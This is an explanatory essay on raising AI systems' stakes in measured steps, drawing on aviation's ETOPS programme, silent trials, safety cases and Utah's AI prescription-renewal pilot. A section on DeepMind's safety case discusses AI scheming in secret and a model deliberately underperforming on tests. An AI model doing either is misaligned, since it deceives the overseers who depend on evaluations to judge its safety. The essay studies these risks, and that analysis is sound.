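Even in a familiar business, a check can become a formality. When a new rule on trading risks took effect in 2011, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed they worked as intended. Its staff disagreed about whether some procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only confirm that they existed. In March 2012 the chief executive signed the annual certificate, after eight senior employees had signed their own. According to the SEC, none of these reviews had covered what would happen if the order router malfunctioned, as it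 did that August.

An organisation can find out whether a safety practice works by staging a failure. Google causes outages in its own systems to see how they and its engineers respond. Swimming pool managers stage mock drownings that lifeguards can't tell from real ones. A hospital could put known errors into an AI's advice about simulated patients, and count how many its doctors catch and how many they report. If the doctors miss most of the errors, the hospital's rule that a doctor must check every answer gives patients very little protection.

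## What is required before the stakes are raised?

Aviation regulators have already let one technology move in steps from places where a failure is survivable to places where it may not be. American airliners with two engines once had to stay within 60 minutes' flying time of an airport in case an engine stopped, which kept them off the most direct ocean routes. From 1977 the FAA let them fly further from airports as evidence about their engines accumulated. This programme of *extended operations*, or ETOPS, is a good model for AI developers because it states exactly what evidence is required for each step.

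### How twin-engine aircraft crossed the oceans

The limit rose to 75 minutes for some Caribbean flights in 1977, to 120 minutes in 1985 and to 180 minutes in 1988, according to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007). To qualify, an aircraft type with a particular engine normally needed 250,000 engine-hours in service and a low enough rate of in-flight engine shutdowns. An airline needed a year's experience with that combination before it could fly 120-minute routes, and another year on those routes before 180-minute ones.

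The table uses the shutdown limits in the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, part of its design rules for airliners. The last column is each rate multiplied by the length of the diversion, assuming the engines fail independently.

| Longest diversion on one engine | Most shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours | Average running time between shutdowns | Chance that the other engine stops during the diversion |
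|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 20,000 hours | 1 in 10,000 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 50,000 hours | About 1 in 17,000 |
| 240 minutes | 0.01 | 100,000 hours | 1 in 25,000 |

The permitted distance doubles from the first row to the last, but the engines must be five times as reliable, so each diversion is less dangerous.

Suppose a twin-engine aircraft makes a ten-hour flight with engines that just meet the shutdown-rate limit for 180-minute diversions. One engine will shut down on about one flight in 2,500, and the other will then fail during the diversion on about one flight in 42 million. Airlines would have to make 125 million flights without a double failure to establish the second figure by counting such failures. At the 1,000 flights a day they had reached by 2004, that would take more than 300 years. The FAA relied instead on single shutdowns, which happen often enough to count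 and which an aircraft near an airport can easily survive.

One cause can stop both engines, so this shortcut has the same weakness that Butler and Finelli found in backup programs. In 1983 a twin-engine airliner landed without power because it had taken on too little fuel, and in 2001 another did so after a fuel leak its crew hadn't noticed. No record of engine shutdowns would have predicted either event. The FAA considered both crews extremely lucky, and its 2007 rule requires new designs to warn of low fuel while the aircraft can still reach an airport. Airlines also need special procedures for maintaining both engines, since a mechanic could make the same mistake on both.

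Flights near land also leave some equipment untested. A cargo hold's fire suppression system has to last for the whole diversion plus 15 minutes, and a backup generator may have to start after hours in extreme cold. Manufacturers must check these systems separately and fly a test diversion with one engine off and other important systems failing.

The evidence was unusually complete because manufacturers had to list every unplanned engine shutdown in the world fleet, including on aircraft that never crossed an ocean, and every case in which an engine lost power without anyone shutting it down. They also had to find a fix for each cause where they could, unless the fleet's shutdown rate was already low enough. Even so, at the highest rate allowed for 180-minute approval, 250,000 engine-hours would produce only about five shutdowns, and a fleet with twice that rate could plausibly have so few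 by luck. The FAA therefore keeps checking the 12-month average rate after approval and can withdraw permission.

An airline with only ten aircraft can also exceed the 0.01 limit for a whole year because of one shutdown. The FAA does not revoke approval because of the rate alone. The airline must investigate the cause of each shutdown and report any corrective action, and the FAA considers further action only if more shutdowns suggest that the fixes aren't working. A small hospital that used AI would need similar treatment, since a single error could make its error rate misleadingly high.

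Shutdown rates have fallen to 0.01 or lower since 1985, half the rate the FAA had thought possible. The agency credits better designs and aggressive maintenance by companies that wanted to stay within the limits. Engines might have improved anyway, but the programme gave manufacturers a commercial reason to find and fix faults that had not yet hurt anyone.

When Boeing introduced the 777, the FAA created a route to approval for aircraft with no service record. The manufacturer must show that it has fixed the problems found on its earlier aircraft, and must pass much more demanding tests on the ground and in flight. Under the ordinary route, experience with another aircraft can replace some of the required hours, but the new aircraft must still accumulate a significant portion of them. The FAA requires manufacturers to apply the lessons of older aircraft, but gives those aircraft's track records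 only partial credit.

### What a chatbot lacks

ETOPS worked because an engine does the same job over land and sea, its main failure was already familiar and hard for crews to overlook, and regulators could measure each step in minutes of flying time from an airport. A chatbot moving from recipes to drug doses has none of these advantages. Its developer changes it every few weeks, it can fail in ways nobody has listed, and patients may never learn that its advice was bad. There is also no comparable unit for measuring how much riskier drug doses are than recipes.

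Developers can supply some of what is missing by freezing one version of the model, choosing a failure they know how to recognise, such as an overdose, and having someone check every case for it. They can also raise the stakes in measurable steps. A hospital might first let the system adjust doses by up to 5% without a doctor, then by up to 10% if the rate of wrong adjustments stays below a limit the hospital set in advance. The resulting track record would come from the medical job itself, and would not include years of answering questions about cooking.

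### What aviation regulators propose for AI

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, adopts the principle "Gain experience in lower-risk applications". The FAA suggests starting with experimental aircraft and small drones. On larger aircraft, it would start with functions whose failure has only minor effects and allow more critical ones over time. It hopes to learn from this experience how to assess AI. Flying a drone safely for a year can help engineers design better tests for an airliner, but they can't infer from that record how often the airliner's system will fail.

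Even choosing a low-risk use requires care. AIN's *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2024) gives the example of pilot aids that reduce workload and crew sizes. Software that helps two pilots leaves the human fallback in place, but using the same software to replace one of them removes half of that fallback.

The FAA also distinguishes *learned* AI, which stays fixed in service, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing as it operates. A developer may use data from flights to improve a learned system, but must assess the safety of each new version before it flies. The FAA regards learning systems as a research topic for now. These rules allow iterative deployment, but only as fast as the developer can assess each version.

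The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) orders its steps by how much the machine does without a person. AI first assists people, then works alongside them, and finally operates with little or no supervision. The agency expected the first approvals for assistance in 2025, for large airliners with a single pilot in about 2035, and for full autonomy probably after 2050. It based these dates on industry forecasts and did not set them as targets.

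Experience with cars suggests the middle step may be harder than its position implies, because people supervise capable automation badly. EASA (2026) recognises this problem and advises other authorities that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It would let companies use some AI tools without formal approval if someone fully and independently verifies their output, but would require approval if people rely on the output unchecked. That rule assigns the burden correctly, provided the verification happens.

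The European rules are still developing. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that EASA's November 2025 proposal allows for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". In June 2026, EASA (2026) issued draft guidance on advanced automation, including operations with no human user present. Both regulators have extensive experience of approving dangerous machines, but neither has yet shown that starting with low-risk uses makes AI safer in an airliner.

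### Running silently beside the human

An AI system can also practise a dangerous job without affecting anyone. In a *silent trial*, which car developers call shadow mode, a medical system receives the same information as the doctor and records what it would have done. The doctor never sees its answers, and researchers later compare them with the doctor's decisions. The trial therefore combines the real cases of a high-stakes domain with the low risk of a forgiving one.

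Suppose a silent system and a hospital's pharmacists review the same 10,000 prescriptions and agree on 9,500. Specialists should examine all 500 disagreements, since either side may be right. They should also check some of the agreements, because a hospital that counts every agreement as a success will miss the errors both sides made. If the specialists check 300 agreements and find no mistakes, then by the rule of three the error rate could still be as high as 1%, or 95 errors among the 9,500.

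The results can overstate how well the system performs if its inputs include traces of the doctor's decisions, such as the antibiotic orders that Epic's sepsis model used. Its performance would then drop once doctors began waiting for its advice. Researchers can reduce this risk by giving the system only what was known before the doctor acted.

A silent trial is also less informative when one decision changes the next. If the silent system in a car would have braked and the driver didn't, engineers have to simulate what would have happened next. The same problem arises when a patient's treatment lasts for weeks.

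A silent trial also can't show how people will respond to the system's advice, because nobody sees it. Clinical officers in Nairobi disregarded many good warnings from their AI tool, and members of the public in Bean's study often couldn't pick out a model's correct suggestions. After a successful silent trial, a hospital would still need a stage in which the system gives advice but a doctor decides, with some patients treated without the system for comparison.

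### The safety case and its critics

A developer can bring such evidence together in a safety case. It begins with a claim, such as "this system won't cause a fatal overdose in this hospital", divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. Reviewers then look for *defeaters*, reasons part of the argument may fail. If the claim relies on a program that blocks doses above a fixed maximum, one defeater is that a safe dose for an adult may kill a child. The developer has to answer the objection, perhaps by adding a limit based on weight, or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

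In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, or secretly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. To do so, DeepMind reasoned, a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and *situational awareness*, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances. Test results suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

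*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six outside reviewers, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They praised the case's clear structure but found serious gaps. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or explained which staff would use the model, what for, and under what supervision. The case also had no rule for when it would expire, even though it relies on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which developers keep trying to improve.

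The reviewers questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. They pointed to CrowdStrike's faulty update and Knight Capital's trading losses. In each case, ordinary employees caused great damage with one change that their company's controls failed to stop. CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight's loss of about $460 million falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion monetary threshold for severe harm. The employees meant no harm, but a model with the same access could do as much damage without being especially stealthy.

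Barrett and colleagues' broadest objection is that behavioural tests of a model whose inner workings are hidden cannot by themselves justify a *high-criticality* decision, one in which failure could do severe harm. The results gave moderate support to the claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack the same abilities in actual use. A model might deliberately do badly on tests, or do better with tools and more context. The researchers also wanted evidence about how the company develops and supervises its models.

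They cite earlier work by Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, for this conclusion, but it agrees with what other safety engineers have found. Ladkin and Littlewood also say that assessors of critical software usually need to know how it works inside. ETOPS required an analysis of the aircraft's systems as well as a good record. Nobody can yet fully explain how language models work inside, so a strict reading of this requirement would rule out every high-criticality use. A developer can avoid some of this difficulty by limiting what the model can do, so that the argument for safety rests on an ordinary program that engineers can verify.

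The reviewers judged DeepMind's case by the standard for a deployment decision, though it was unclear whether the company had used the case to make one. They also had little contact with DeepMind, which may have had answers it did not publish. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, a technique they recommend because developers tend to look for evidence that their products are safe. A hospital could do the same by paying someone to argue that its supplier's AI system is unsafe.

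### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions, and that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic if the company keeps to a contract on safety and privacy. The system can only renew what a licensed professional has already prescribed. It may not start or change a treatment, or handle controlled substances.

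People who can't get or afford an appointment may run out of medicine, so slow renewals also carry risk. The system checks for warning signs and drug interactions, and passes doubtful cases to a doctor. Once it is fully autonomous, it will send the other renewals straight to a pharmacy.

The system is supposed to gain that authority in stages. According to Medical Economics (2026), doctors must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system can handle that class alone. Other accounts say the threshold is 250 patients in total. Healthesystems describes three phases. In the first, a doctor reviews each renewal for those 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, doctors review decisions about the next 1,000 patients after the fact. The third has monthly reviews.

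If the threshold were 250 patients in total, the system might handle a rarely used drug only once or twice before it begins to act alone. A separate threshold for each drug class ensures some experience with every class, but by the rule of three, 250 renewals without a serious error would still allow a serious error rate of up to 1.2%.

In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor, TechTarget reports. Doctors agreed with 91% of its recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Without their review, the renewals they disagreed with, about one in 11, would have gone to a pharmacy. Some of the disagreements may have been about harmless matters, such as a patient who was due for a check-up. The doctors worked for Doctronic and the sample was small, so the state's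 AI office has begun an independent review.

A high rate of agreement is also weaker evidence if the doctors see the recommendation before they decide, because people tend to accept a plausible suggestion. Doctronic could test for this by having some doctors decide first, as in a silent trial, or by mixing in a few requests it knows are unsafe.

Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The AI office replied that doctors were still reviewing every recommendation, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*. That is a good defence of the first phase but hardly applies to the later ones, when the danger will be greater. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors. Federal regulators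 seem unlikely to impose these. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws don't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

Utah's pilot has much in common with ETOPS. It gives the system a narrow, repetitive job, lets doctors catch its early mistakes, and increases its authority gradually. But the published descriptions tie each step only to a number of patients or renewals. The FAA also set a maximum failure rate, so an engine that had run for 250,000 hours did not qualify if it had shut down too often. Utah could make its pilot much more convincing by stating how many unsafe renewals, as judged by independent doctors, would keep the system in its current phase.

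### Giving the strongest models to selected users first

In 2026 some AI developers reversed the usual order of release by starting with selected users. Anthropic first offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was very good at finding software weaknesses, and Anthropic wanted defenders to fix them before attackers had similar tools. OpenAI began one launch with trusted partners at the US government's request. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was also open only to selected users when Artificial Analysis ranked it first in October.

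The main danger in Anthropic's case was that the model would do what a malicious user asked. A forgiving consumer launch can't protect against that, because one attacker could cause irreversible damage before the developer learned anything. If the model is released only to selected users, the developer knows who they are, and they can use it for serious work from the start.

A developer learns less about rare failures from a few users than from millions, but the gap may be smaller than it looks if the few report more of the failures they see. Suppose that 1,000 selected users each make 50 requests a day and report every failure, while the public makes five million requests a day but reports only one failure in 100. If the model fails equally often for both groups, the developer will receive the same number of reports from each.

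The objection is stronger when a failure depends on who is using the model. Engineers usually choose the first users in a staged rollout at random, so that those users' experience predicts everyone else's. Security experts are not a random sample, and they could use a model for a year without revealing how it responds to a frightened patient or to a teenager who talks to it all night. A developer that widens access after a successful restricted release should therefore treat the public launch as a new use, with its own small first stage.

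### Do critical fields already move slowly enough?

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that high-stakes fields already have strong protection against hasty adoption. They expect AI to spread slowly there because people can't easily anticipate every condition in which a complex model will work. They reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as assessing the risk that someone will commit a crime, and most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Self-driving cars improved through a cycle of driving, collecting data and driving in harder conditions, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how much developers could expand in each cycle.

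On this view, regulation and caution already force developers to gather evidence before they raise the stakes. Waymo's slow move onto freeways fits the argument well. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite the failure of Epic's sepsis model to show why complex models are hard to validate. But hundreds of hospitals had adopted that model before outsiders discovered how many cases it missed, so the example also shows that critical fields sometimes adopt models too quickly.

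General chatbots are a bigger problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because they can enter a field without any institution adopting them. A hospital may spend two years evaluating an AI system while its patients, and some of its doctors, consult ChatGPT on their phones. The lawyers who filed invented citations used chatbots without waiting for courts to approve them as research tools. Narayanan and Kapoor say society can and must regulate new high-stakes uses as they arise, but a regulator that reviews products by their makers' stated purpose may not notice that such a use has begun.

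The developer is often in a better position to notice, because it can measure how many of its users ask about drug doses or chest pain. It could then apply the precautions of a medical launch to those conversations without waiting for a hospital to buy the product. Those precautions include tests on real cases, review by independent doctors and a limit on failures.
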